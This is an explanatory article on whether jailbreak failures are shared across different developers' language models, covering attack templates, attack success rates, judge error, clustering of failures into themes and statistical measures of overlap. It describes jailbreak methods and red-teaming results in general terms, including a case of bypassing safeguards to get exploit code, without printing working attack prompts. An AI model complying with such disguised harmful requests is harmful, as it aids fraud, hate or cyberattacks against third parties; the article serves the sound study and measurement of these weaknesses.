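# Do different AI models fail on the same harmful requests? Shared themes in jailbreak failures across developers

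## What counts as a jailbreak failure, and when do two models share one?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most models that companies offer to the public have also been trained to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or a weapon. Since the first months of ChatGPT, users have shared prompts that get past these refusals, called jailbreaks, and some of them work on several companies' models. How much the models' failures overlap is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a failure and what counts as sharing one.

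### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, a training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts a very large body of text well. A pretraining run is the whole of this process, from random parameter values to a finished base model. A base model continues whatever text a user types and has not been trained to refuse requests.

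Safety training comes after pretraining. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes how developers fine-tune models such as GPT-4 and Claude on human preferences and feedback from other AI systems, so that the models refuse certain categories of prompt. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recipe from open research, putting each of its one-billion-parameter base models through the same two steps to produce safety-tuned models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers, some of which are refusals of harmful prompts. Direct preference optimization then shifts the model towards the better of two candidate answers.

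"Harmful" has no fixed meaning in this research. Wei and colleagues use the term "restricted behaviors" for whatever a safety-tuned model was trained to avoid, so the developer decides what counts. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published its rules for cybersecurity in July 2026. Its filters are designed to block requests for ransomware. They also block exploit development, although security professionals do it every day. As a deliberate safety margin, they block a large share of low-risk work too, such as scanning public systems. Another developer may set different rules, so the same answer can count as a failure for one company's model and be acceptable for another's.

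A benchmark full of requests that aren't clearly harmful will also make unrelated models look alike in their failures if most models answer them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, where models had complied with between 31% and 52% of the undisguised requests. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they found that one clearly violated OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline and two did not violate it.

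### Plain requests, jailbreaks and templates

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines a jailbreak in terms of a harmful request P that the safety-tuned model would normally refuse. The attacker transforms P into a new prompt T(P), for instance by rewording it or wrapping it in other text. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response to T(P) fulfils what P asked for. The response is judged against P rather than T(P) because the transformation can change the text so much that the purpose no longer shows.

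*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of the plain requests in an English benchmark. How much this rate rose depended on the transformation. One jailbreak method raised it to 61.0%, another only to 15.0%. The unsafe answers to plain requests are failures too, even though those requests weren't disguised.

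A single refusal also doesn't show that a model will refuse next time, since most models pick their words partly at random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model from Meta. It refused all of them when asked once. They then sent each request 100 times in its original wording, and a fairly strict automated evaluator found at least one successful answer for half of the requests.

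A jailbreak prompt can combine a harmful request with an attack template, which is the text wrapped around the request. Suppose a bookshop trains an assistant never to reveal how a novel ends. "Who is the murderer in this book?" is a request. "Write a letter to my aunt in which you answer this question", followed by a gap, is an attack template, and a question about any novel fits into the gap. The prompts that Chang and colleagues used include 1,212 built this way, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 templates. A researcher can use such a set to examine whether a model failed because of the request, the template, or that particular pairing.

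### The model and the product around it

Everything so far concerns a model on its own, but a commercial product usually adds other protections. The term "safeguards" covers the model's refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. A prompt could therefore fail on one and succeed on the other even though the underlying model is the same.

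The filters make it harder to compare companies. When they block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a careless tester could record Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without the filters measures a version the public cannot use, while a score with them measures something Anthropic can retune at any time. Tests on open models, such as those of Chang and colleagues, mostly measure the effects of training, whereas tests on products measure the whole system, including any filters and fallback model. Two products may therefore block the same prompt for different reasons.

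### Counting failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge labels as harmful compliance. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured ASR. Nguyen and colleagues tested a family of translation-based attacks against three open models. The ASR was 96.0% when the judge only checked that stock refusal phrases were absent, but 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. They read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so those answers contained no refusal but gave no help with the request. Judges also differ in what they define as a success, as well as in accuracy. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a partly successful jailbreak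 as a success in its yes-or-no comparison, and Chang and colleagues count every coherent answer that is not a refusal.

A judge that errs more on one model than on another does particular damage to comparisons. Let α be the true share of harmful answers. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected result is

measured ASR = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

In their example, two systems each have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates differ (60% and 46%) only because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system. It catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second.

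Many papers also report success per request, where a reader would expect success per attempt. Researchers try each request several times and record a success if any try gets through. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, that is 1% with one try, about 60% with 90 tries and 98% with 392. One well-known study allowed its own method 392 tries and the rival method one.

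Most of these figures come from single-turn tests, in which the researcher sends one prompt and judges one answer. In a multi-turn test, the researcher attempts the jailbreak over a conversation. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that Anthropic argued in a November 13, 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use. That is probably right, but conversations are poorly suited to comparing models, because when each message depends on the model's last answer, no two models receive the same prompts.

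### Three ways to share a failure

Two models with the same ASR may fail on entirely different prompts. To compare where models fail, researchers need a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each model, where each cell shows how often that prompt jailbroke that model. A model's column is its failure profile, which Chang and colleagues call a vulnerability profile. They filled in such a table for 3,212 jailbreak prompts and 150 models, with 20 answers per cell, or about 9.6 million answers in total. All the comparisons between models use some version of this table, though many studies publish only its averages.

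Two models can share a failure in three ways. The same prompt may break both. Requests about the same subject may get through more often than others in both, whatever the wording. Or the same template may work best on both, whatever request it carries. An invented example shows that any of these can hold without the others. It has four models, four requests (two about fraud and two about hate speech) and two templates (a letter and a quiz). A cross marks a failure.

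| Request | Template | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud 1 | Letter | × | | | × |
| Fraud 1 | Quiz | | × | | |
| Fraud 2 | Letter | × | | | |
| Fraud 2 | Quiz | | × | | |
| Hate speech 1 | Letter | | | × | |
| Hate speech 1 | Quiz | | | | × |
| Hate speech 2 | Letter | | | × | |
| Hate speech 2 | Quiz | | | | × |

Models A and B both fail on fraud requests, but never on the same prompt. Of the two, only A fails when the request is in the letter, and only B fails when it is in the quiz. Models A and C both fail with the letter, but A fails on fraud and C on hate speech. Models A and D both fail on one prompt, the first fraud request in a letter. D's other failures are all on hate speech requests in the quiz.

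Real models show the same kind of divergence. Chang and colleagues compared models pretrained on the same data but with different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the data. Across prompts, the failure rates of two such models had an average correlation of 0.811, where 1 would be a perfect match. Yet the same template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs. Two models can therefore tend to fail on the same prompts even when different templates work best on them.

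### One common gap, or many separate ones

CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) treats themes that recur across companies as evidence of a gap in how the whole industry trains its models. The center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, listed eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on which one template worked with almost identical wording, and seven on which another did. It inferred "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". The notice records that the templates worked but gives no success rate for any product, so it is evidence of shared templates and shows little about shared prompts or subjects.

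The opposing view, that each model has its own weaknesses and the overlap is shallow, has less support than the large differences in test results first suggest. The research nonprofit FAR.AI stressed these differences in a press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques against each of four leading models and looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. It found 448 on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But FAR.AI adds that other developers already defend against these techniques, and a once-common weakness that two companies have since fixed would produce the same numbers.

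Whether models share a weakness affects who has to fix it and how. If they do, the fix lies in what the companies have in common, such as training methods and safety data, and it makes sense to warn all the companies at once. If the weaknesses are separate, each company has to search its own model, and a fix at one doesn't help users of another. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another.

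A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide who should fix a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the problem was not unique to Fable 5, reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. That would be a shared failure only if the other developers had meant their models to refuse. In any case, Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

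The industry's draft rules for grading jailbreaks also depend on what other models can do. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposes to rate a cybersecurity jailbreak primarily by what it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, including other language models. A weakness shared by every company's model could therefore get the lowest rating, zero, from each company. The Forum says a zero is no reason to ignore a flaw, and it is taking comments on the draft until December 21.

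## How are failures grouped into themes?

A test of several models can produce hundreds of prompts that the models failed to refuse, which researchers then sort into themes. A theme is a group of failures that share a subject, a framing or a pattern of which models fail. Researchers look for themes by sorting requests under a prewritten list of harms, clustering prompts with similar meanings, clustering prompts together with the models' answers, or clustering prompts that break the same models. These methods can produce quite different themes from the same failures, so whether two companies' models appear to share a theme can depend on the method used.

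### Sorting requests by a fixed list

A hazard taxonomy is a list of harm categories, such as fraud or hate speech, written before testing starts. Researchers assign each request a category from the list and calculate how often each model fails in each category. Because the list stays the same, they can compare results for models tested months apart.

Grouping failures is difficult because each public benchmark of harmful requests has its own list of categories, or none. To build a scale of test difficulty, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) merged three benchmarks in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. They took 200 requests from HarmBench, 520 from AdvBench and 313 from StrongREJECT, and wrote 30 more themselves. They then removed 183 near-duplicates and five requests involving the sexual abuse of children, which left 875. They categorized these using a shortened, nine-category version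 of the hazard taxonomy from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons.

Of the 875 requests, 494 already had a label with an exact counterpart on the new list, so relabelling them was mechanical. A DeepSeek model classified the other 381, which came from AdvBench or from a leftover HarmBench category called "harmful". It marked 96.1% of its labels as high-confidence, but that doesn't measure how often a person would have agreed with them. Wang and colleagues left nine requests uncategorized because they fitted no category.

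Wang and colleagues adjusted the themes before testing any model. They included the 30 handwritten requests because none of the three benchmarks covered privacy or suicide and self-harm. They made hacking its own category because HarmBench has so many requests about it, whereas MLCommons treats it as a kind of non-violent crime. They also dropped intellectual property, so a model whose only weakness was copyright would show no failures.

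One safeguard is to choose the themes before inspecting the models' outputs, so that nobody can define a theme to fit the failures. *DANGERLENS* (2026), for example, fixes in advance how the categories of many benchmarks map to eight broader ones, such as privacy abuse and economic wrongdoing.

Choosing how specific to make the categories is harder. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) presents its safety results under four headings, and 67.13% of the prompts fall under "Illicit". Two models could fail equally often under that heading but on entirely different crimes. However, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which uses 19 categories, reports that the more specific the categories are, the more often one example belongs in several. Its annotators also labelled examples inconsistently.

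Short lists of harm categories also make correlations between models imprecise. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compares pairs of models by their failure rates in five categories, so each correlation rests on five points. Even a correlation of 0.9 then has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.99. The paper rightly calls these results exploratory, and any claim that two models have "the same profile" across a handful of categories needs the same caution.

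Still, a fixed list can be applied to training data as well as tests, so it can show more easily than the other methods whether models fail more often on harms that their training rarely covered. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applies one list of eleven harm categories to both. The categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 38.6% of the test prompts. Models trained in the standard way gave harmful answers to 29.7% of those test prompts, compared with 16.5% for the better-covered categories. This doesn't prove that thin coverage caused the failures, but it gives developers a possible cause to investigate.

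All these schemes label the prompt. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) labels the prompt and the response separately, which gives four combinations of safe and harmful for each category. In one of these, which the paper calls drift, the prompt is safe in a category but the response is harmful in it. For example, if a model gives a hateful answer to a harmless question about a neighbour, labelling only the prompt will put the failure under the wrong subject or miss it.

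### Clustering prompts by meaning

Clustering groups prompts by similarity, so it can find themes that nobody thought to put on a fixed list of categories. An embedding model first turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups embeddings that lie close together. A person or a language model reads a few typical prompts from each group and names the group.

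Two clustering algorithms, k-means and HDBSCAN, come up repeatedly. With k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns every prompt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats until the clusters barely change. HDBSCAN finds dense regions of prompts, and the researcher sets a minimum cluster size instead of k. It leaves out prompts that don't fit a cluster, treating them as noise.

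Research on harmful outputs began grouping similar attacks in 2022, with Perez and colleagues' *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* and Ganguli and colleagues' *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Both teams had far more attacks than anyone could comfortably read one by one.

A recent example shows what the method picks up. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) clusters the prompts of several safety benchmarks and finds six groups. A language model named them, and its most distinct categories included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons and privacy. To judge how well the groups separate, the paper uses the silhouette score, which compares two distances for each prompt. Let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to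 the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all prompts. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the clusters run into one another. The six groups scored 0.472, which is a fairly clear separation.

The clusters also showed which topics each benchmark emphasised. Prompts from GretelAI leaned towards privacy, for example, and those from WildGuardMix towards self-harm. This is useful when building a benchmark, but no model had answered the prompts yet, so the clusters described only what people chose to ask. Identifying themes of failure also requires the failure rates for each cluster.

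Embeddings can also test a hazard taxonomy by showing whether texts with the same label resemble each other. *HarmProfile* (2026) embeds harmful text produced by models and labels each piece with its harm category. Hate, privacy and sexual content formed tight groups, while fraud and illicit activity spread out and partly overlapped. These groups appear in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which keeps similar texts close together but can distort how wide a group looks, so the spread is suggestive at best. If the difference is real, "both models fail on fraud" is a weaker claim than "both models fail on hate speech", because "fraud" covers a wider range of content.

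Jailbreaks complicate this method because an attack template can be many times longer than the request inside it. The embedding of the whole prompt will then probably reflect the template more than the request, so the clusters will group prompts by framing. In the bookshop example, every letter to the aunt would end up in the same cluster, whichever novel it asked about. This works if the researcher wants to group failures by framing, but embedding only the request is better for grouping them by subject.

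### Adding the model's answer

Two failures on the same subject may have little else in common. A model asked about medication might invent a dose, or it might give a correct dose to someone who has just described a plan to misuse it. Prompt embeddings can't separate these cases if the prompts are alike. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which simulates conversations about crises such as addiction and depression, clusters the scenarios and the models' harmful responses separately, so it can distinguish what the conversations were about from what the models did wrong in them.

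*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds of information into one embedding. The tool looks for a model's weaknesses by writing new test questions, focusing more on areas where earlier questions produced errors. The questions all have known answers, cover subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and basic programming, and include no harmful requests.

A language model (GPT-5.2) compares each wrong answer with the correct one and writes a short description of the error. The tool joins this description to the question, embeds the two as a single text, and clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN. Huang and colleagues explain that embeddings of the question alone tend to cluster by topic, which groups different mistakes together.

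The naming step is the part most worth borrowing. A language model is given three failures from the middle of the cluster and some from its edge, each edge failure paired with the most similar question that the model under test got right. Suppose the bookshop's assistant gives away the murderer in a letter to an aunt and in a letter to a neighbour. These two failures suggest the theme "letters". If the assistant refuses when the letter is to a newspaper, "private letters" describes the theme better, and the bookshop knows more about what it has to fix. Huang and colleagues argue that without such contrasts the describing model cannot identify what separates failure from success, and that without the edge cases it tends to make the theme too broad.

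Human checks of whether the clusters were coherent and distinct gave an accuracy of 93.3%. But for five of the models tested, between 31.7% and 50.5% of the cases were classed as noise, so the themes leave out about a third to a half of what the tool found.

I'd also be cautious about counting themes.

Models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.864), which Huang and colleagues read as a sign that weaker models fail in more diverse ways. But in the four models for which they give cluster sizes, clusters averaged between 10.6 and 13.6 members. If clusters stay about the same size, more failures will produce more clusters whether or not the failures are more varied.

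A more basic obstacle to comparing companies is that the tool adapts its questions to the model it is testing. Two models therefore never face the same set, and their themes can match only in how somebody describes them. For jailbreaks, the only correct answer to compare with is a refusal, so the error description would have to record how the model complied, for instance by playing along with a story or giving half the answer. Huang and colleagues leave open-ended questions like these to future work.

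### Clustering by which models fail

The remaining method can use the table of results alone, without the text of the prompts, and group prompts that the same models failed on. An invented example with six prompts and four models shows how much these groups can differ from groups based on subject. A 1 marks a failure.

| Prompt | Model P | Model Q | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
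| Fraud 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate speech 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hate speech 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medical advice 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medical advice 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Sorting by subject gives one pair each for fraud, hate speech, and medical advice. Sorting by failure pattern gives three different pairs: Fraud 1 with Hate speech 1, Fraud 2 with Medical advice 2, and Hate speech 2 with Medical advice 1.

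Each grouping also leaves out information. No fraud prompt breaks both P and R, but grouping by subject makes fraud look like a weakness of all four models. Grouping by failure pattern shows that P and Q behave alike, as do R and S, but not what Fraud 1 and Hate speech 1 have in common. It might be a template, a language or chance, and someone has to read the prompts to find out.

Prompts can be grouped by which models fail on them. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports results for 6,000 prompts on seven models. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, and all seven did so for only 18. Another 43 drew harmful responses from all three of Google's Gemma models and from no model in another family. Those 43 share a failure pattern, so they form a theme whatever their subjects. Seven models allow only 128 possible patterns,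 so a researcher can find the groups by sorting the table of results. With more models, or with gaps in the table, this takes a clustering algorithm.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) presents such a method and tests it mainly on 2,664 ordinary tasks in maths, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. These tasks measure capability and include no harmful requests, so the results demonstrate the method but are not evidence about jailbreaks.

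Saban collected pass/fail results for 18 models and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. Every task then got two vectors, one for the meaning of its text and one for its 18 results. After scaling both to length 1, Saban joined them end to end:

combined vector = [α × meaning, (1 − α) × results].

The weight α sets how much meaning counts relative to results. The squared distance between two tasks is α² times the squared distance in meaning plus (1 − α)² times the squared distance in results. Saban chose α = 0.1, which gives meaning a weight of 0.01 and results a weight of 0.81, so results count 81 times as much.

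For the six invented prompts, suppose that prompts on the same subject have identical meaning vectors and that prompts on different subjects have vectors at right angles, a squared distance of 2. At α = 0.1, the squared distance between the two fraud prompts is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, because they broke different models. Between Fraud 1 and Hate speech 1, it is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. At α = 0.9, the two distances swap, and the prompts pair up by subject again.

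The remaining steps are familiar. A program compresses the combined vectors to 30 dimensions, HDBSCAN finds the clusters, and GPT-5.4 names each one after seeing the five tasks nearest its centre. Saban split one very large cluster of 278 tasks in two and ended up with 25. The same procedure with other values of α gave different results:

| α | Clusters | Silhouette | Clusters spanning several benchmarks | Tasks left out as noise |
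|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (results only) | 16 | 0.21 | 81.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 25 | 0.119 | 86.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0.28 | 78.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.15 | 66.7% | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.08 | 25.0% | 16.4% |
| 1 (meaning only) | 15 | 0.09 | 40.0% | 45.2% |

Saban stresses the contrast between 86.7% and 40.0%. Clusters based mostly on results combine general knowledge with programming, or science with maths, while clusters based on meaning tend to stay within one benchmark. Saban takes this to mean that knowing which models fail on a task is more useful for organizing failures than knowing the task's content.

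The figures don't fully support that conclusion. Nearly all random clusters would also span several benchmarks, so a high percentage shows that the grouping departs from subject matter, but not that it is good. Saban says that the silhouette score decided the choice of α, yet α = 0.3 scores higher than α = 0.1. No whole number of clusters out of 25 gives 86.7%, but 13 out of 15 does, and an earlier version of the clustering had 15 clusters.

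The underlying table also has problems. Twelve of the 18 models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and 55.2% of all entries were missing. Saban filled each gap with that model's average. At least one leading model failed 98.2% of the tasks in a benchmark of basic Python problems and 91.0% of those in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Leading models usually do well on both, so faulty scoring probably accounts for some of these failures. In other papers too, a scoring fault that affects every model would look the same as a weakness they all share.

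Saban found two such faults in smaller studies that used the same method. In a set of 363 conversation tasks, one cluster of 21 contained only failures by GPT-5.4, which Saban attributed to the test software. In a study of attacks on AI agents, one of three groups reflected an unreliable judge. Clustering by failure pattern may therefore be a decent way to find broken tests.

### Are the clusters real?

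Clustering algorithms usually find clusters in almost any data, so Saban ran a permutation test. The test kept the cluster labels fixed and shuffled each model's results across the tasks. This preserved each model's overall pass rate but removed any tendency of models to fail on the same tasks. The average silhouette score across 1,000 shuffles was −0.085, and no shuffle scored near the 0.140 measured on the real data (in a rerun that produced 23 clusters).

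This test is weaker evidence than it looks because the algorithm had drawn the clusters to fit the real results, so the cluster labels were bound to fit shuffled results worse. Even if the original table had been random, the test would probably have come out the same way. A fairer test would cluster each shuffled table afresh and compare the best scores. Saban skipped this because of the computation required.

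The leave-one-model-out test is more convincing, because the model it tests played no part in forming the clusters. Saban removed one of the 18 models, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and used them to choose a small sample of tasks for the missing model. The results were used to rank the clusters from that model's weakest to its strongest. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation. With 50 tasks, sampling by cluster reached 0.81, against 0.34 for random sampling and 0.64 for sampling evenly by benchmark. With 500 tasks, sampling by cluster reached 0.82, behind sampling by benchmark at 0.85 and a method that picked the most uncertain tasks at 1.00.

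In a second version of the test, Saban predicted which clusters the missing model would mostly fail. The score is the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a cluster the model fails above one it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Copying the results of the most similar model scored 0.88. But a majority vote of the other models scored 0.74, so a good part of the success comes from some clusters being hard for nearly every model. Saban held out only models of roughly the same ability as the rest and makes no claim about much stronger ones.

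To apply this test to jailbreaks, researchers could leave out one company's models, form themes from the other models' failures, and check whether those themes predict where the omitted models fail. Themes that pass would be much better evidence that models from different companies fail in similar ways than a set of similar-sounding theme names.

### Choices that change the themes

Even with HDBSCAN, the number of clusters depends partly on the researcher's choices. Huang and colleagues tested different combinations of its two main settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination did so under 55% to 82% of the combinations on average, depending on the model. They call the clustering stable, but at the lower end, a pair that one analyst groups together has only slightly better than an even chance of staying together under another analyst's settings.

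The inputs to the embedding matter at least as much, as the different values of α show, and so does the treatment of missing results. When Saban filled the gaps with zeros instead of averages, the 25 clusters became 10 and the silhouette score rose from 0.119 to 0.774. The higher score doesn't make zeros the right choice, since they give many tasks identical entries that don't come from any model's results. Even with no missing results, chance can decide which cluster a prompt joins if each prompt is tried only once. An easy way to check the text embeddings is to repeat the analysis with a second embedding model, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* does when it compares training prompts with test prompts.

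Each cluster then needs a name. Saban had a second model, GPT-5.4-nano, label the earlier set of 15 clusters, and it chose the same type of failure for 73.3% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.25. All the disagreements were over whether a cluster showed faulty reasoning or missing knowledge. The second model also judged whether sampled tasks fitted the existing names of their clusters. It found that 54.7% did overall, compared with 93.3% for arithmetic clusters and 30.0% for the two halves of the very large cluster. Someone comparing two companies' models should therefore compare the prompts in their clusters, and treat matching names only as a hint that the failures are similar.

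The last choice is whether to cluster all the prompts or only those a model failed on. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, 670 of them about crime, and a model fails on 10% of prompts regardless of subject. It will fail on 67 prompts about crime and 33 others. Clustering only the failures will produce a large crime theme for this model and every other model tested on the benchmark, even though prompts about crime are no more likely to cause failures than the rest. Clustering all 1,000 prompts first and then calculating the failure rate in each cluster avoids this mistake.

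## How is overlap between models measured, and what can inflate it?

Two models that each fail on many prompts will share some failures by chance. Researchers therefore compare the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. Even then, unrelated models can look alike if the judge makes the same mistakes on both, or if the test contains prompts that almost any model fails on.

### Shared failures and chance

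Suppose models A and B answer the same N prompts, and A fails on a of them and B on b. If the two models fail independently, B should fail on the same proportion of A's failures as of the whole test. This gives

expected overlap = a × b / N.

Lift is the number of shared failures divided by this figure, so unrelated models should have a lift of about 1. The Jaccard index ignores chance and gives the shared failures as a proportion of all the prompts that broke at least one of the two models:

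Jaccard = shared / (a + b − shared).

Researchers also correlate the two failure profiles. When each prompt is simply a pass or a failure, the correlation is

correlation = (N × shared − a × b) / √(a × (N − a) × b × (N − b)).

For example, two models might each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts and share 60 of those failures. They would share 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 failures by chance, so the lift is 6. The Jaccard index is 60/140, or 0.43, and the correlation is 50,000/90,000, or 0.56.

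In smaller tests, luck can produce a high lift. If two unrelated models each fail on 10 of 100 prompts, they will share one failure on average, but about 6% of the time they will share three or more. A lift of 3 could easily be luck in a test of this size, particularly if a researcher compares many pairs of models.

The measures also diverge when one model fails much more often than the other. Suppose A fails on 100 of the 1,000 prompts, B fails on 400, and B's failures include all of A's. The Jaccard index is only 0.25 and the correlation 0.41, but the lift is 2.5, the highest possible value at these failure rates. For such a pair, it helps to report the percentage of each model's failures that the other shares, which is 100% for A's failures and 25% for B's.

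Lift can also be calculated for more than two models. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which studies people whom several algorithms all fail, divides the observed rate of such failures by the expected rate. The expected rate becomes tiny when there are many models. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, all seven models failed on 18 of the 6,000 prompts, although no single model can have failed on more than 509. Seven models that failed independently at rates that low would share fewer than 0.0002 failures on average, so the lift is above 90,000. The most likely reason is that nearly any model refuses most of the prompts, while a few prompts are hard for any model to refuse.

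### Agreement corrected for chance

Two models can also agree by refusing the same prompts. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, which counts both kinds of agreement, to compare image-recognition networks with people. Let c_obs be the proportion of prompts on which both models fail or both refuse. If their failure rates are f_A and f_B, chance gives

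c_exp = f_A × f_B + (1 − f_A) × (1 − f_B),

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

κ is 0 when models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. The two models that share 60 failures also share 860 refusals, so they agree on 92% of the 1,000 prompts. But two unrelated models that each refuse 90% of prompts would agree on 82% by chance, so κ is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56.

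That equals the correlation, as it always does when the models have equal failure rates. When the rates differ, κ is closer to zero than the correlation is, because it counts a difference in the overall rate as disagreement. For the pair in which B's failures include all of A's, κ is 0.29 and the correlation is 0.41. Geirhos and colleagues prefer κ because they consider correlation unsuitable for measuring agreement. But correlation seems better for finding weaknesses that a strong model shares with a weak one.

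They also point out that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient evidence that two systems use the same strategy. Two models with a high κ tend to fail on the same requests, but possibly for different reasons.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended error consistency to multiple-choice tests. Its measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the possible answers and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. CAPA reduces to error consistency when there are only two outcomes and no probabilities, so it adds nothing to a test that records only refusals and failures. It could help if researchers first sorted the failures, for instance into full, partial and useless answers, because two models that failed in different ways would then no longer count as agreeing.

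### Noise from too few answers

Random variation can hide overlap as well as create it. Because a model's answers vary from one try to the next, even two identical models will correlate at less than 1. A correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904 estimates what the correlation would be without this noise:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_A × ρ_B).

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ is each model's reliability, meaning how well its failure profile would correlate with a second profile from the same number of new answers. Chang and colleagues estimated it by splitting each model's 20 answers per prompt into two halves and correlating the resulting profiles. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full 20 answers is

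ρ = 2h / (1 + h).

In a batch of twelve models, reliabilities were between 0.935 and 0.953. Pairs from different pretraining runs had an average measured correlation of 0.767, which rose to about 0.81 after correcting for imperfect reliability.

The correction matters far more when each model answers each prompt only once. The reliabilities Chang and colleagues report imply a reliability of about 0.42 to 0.50 for a single answer. Two models with a true correlation of 0.81 would then appear to correlate at only about 0.37. Low overlap in a study that collects one answer per prompt may therefore mostly reflect noise.

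Corrected values are estimates and can come out slightly above 1. Chang and colleagues got values of up to 1.004 when they trained the same models twice. The correction removes only noise that changes from one answer to the next. If the judge misreads the same prompt every time, the profile will look more reliable than it is.

### Removing prompt difficulty

Some prompts break models more easily than others, which creates overlap even between models that otherwise have nothing in common. In the 1,000-prompt example, suppose that all the failures fall among the 500 prompts that are easiest to break. Within those 500, chance would produce 100 × 100 / 500 = 20 shared failures instead of 10, so the lift drops from 6 to 3. The correlation drops only from 0.56 to 0.50, and the Jaccard index doesn't change, so lift is much more sensitive to the mix of prompts than the other two measures.

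There is a general formula for this effect. Suppose each prompt has its own probability of breaking a model, which is the same for both models, and nothing else connects them. If M is the average of these probabilities and V their variance across prompts, then

lift from difficulty alone = 1 + V / M².

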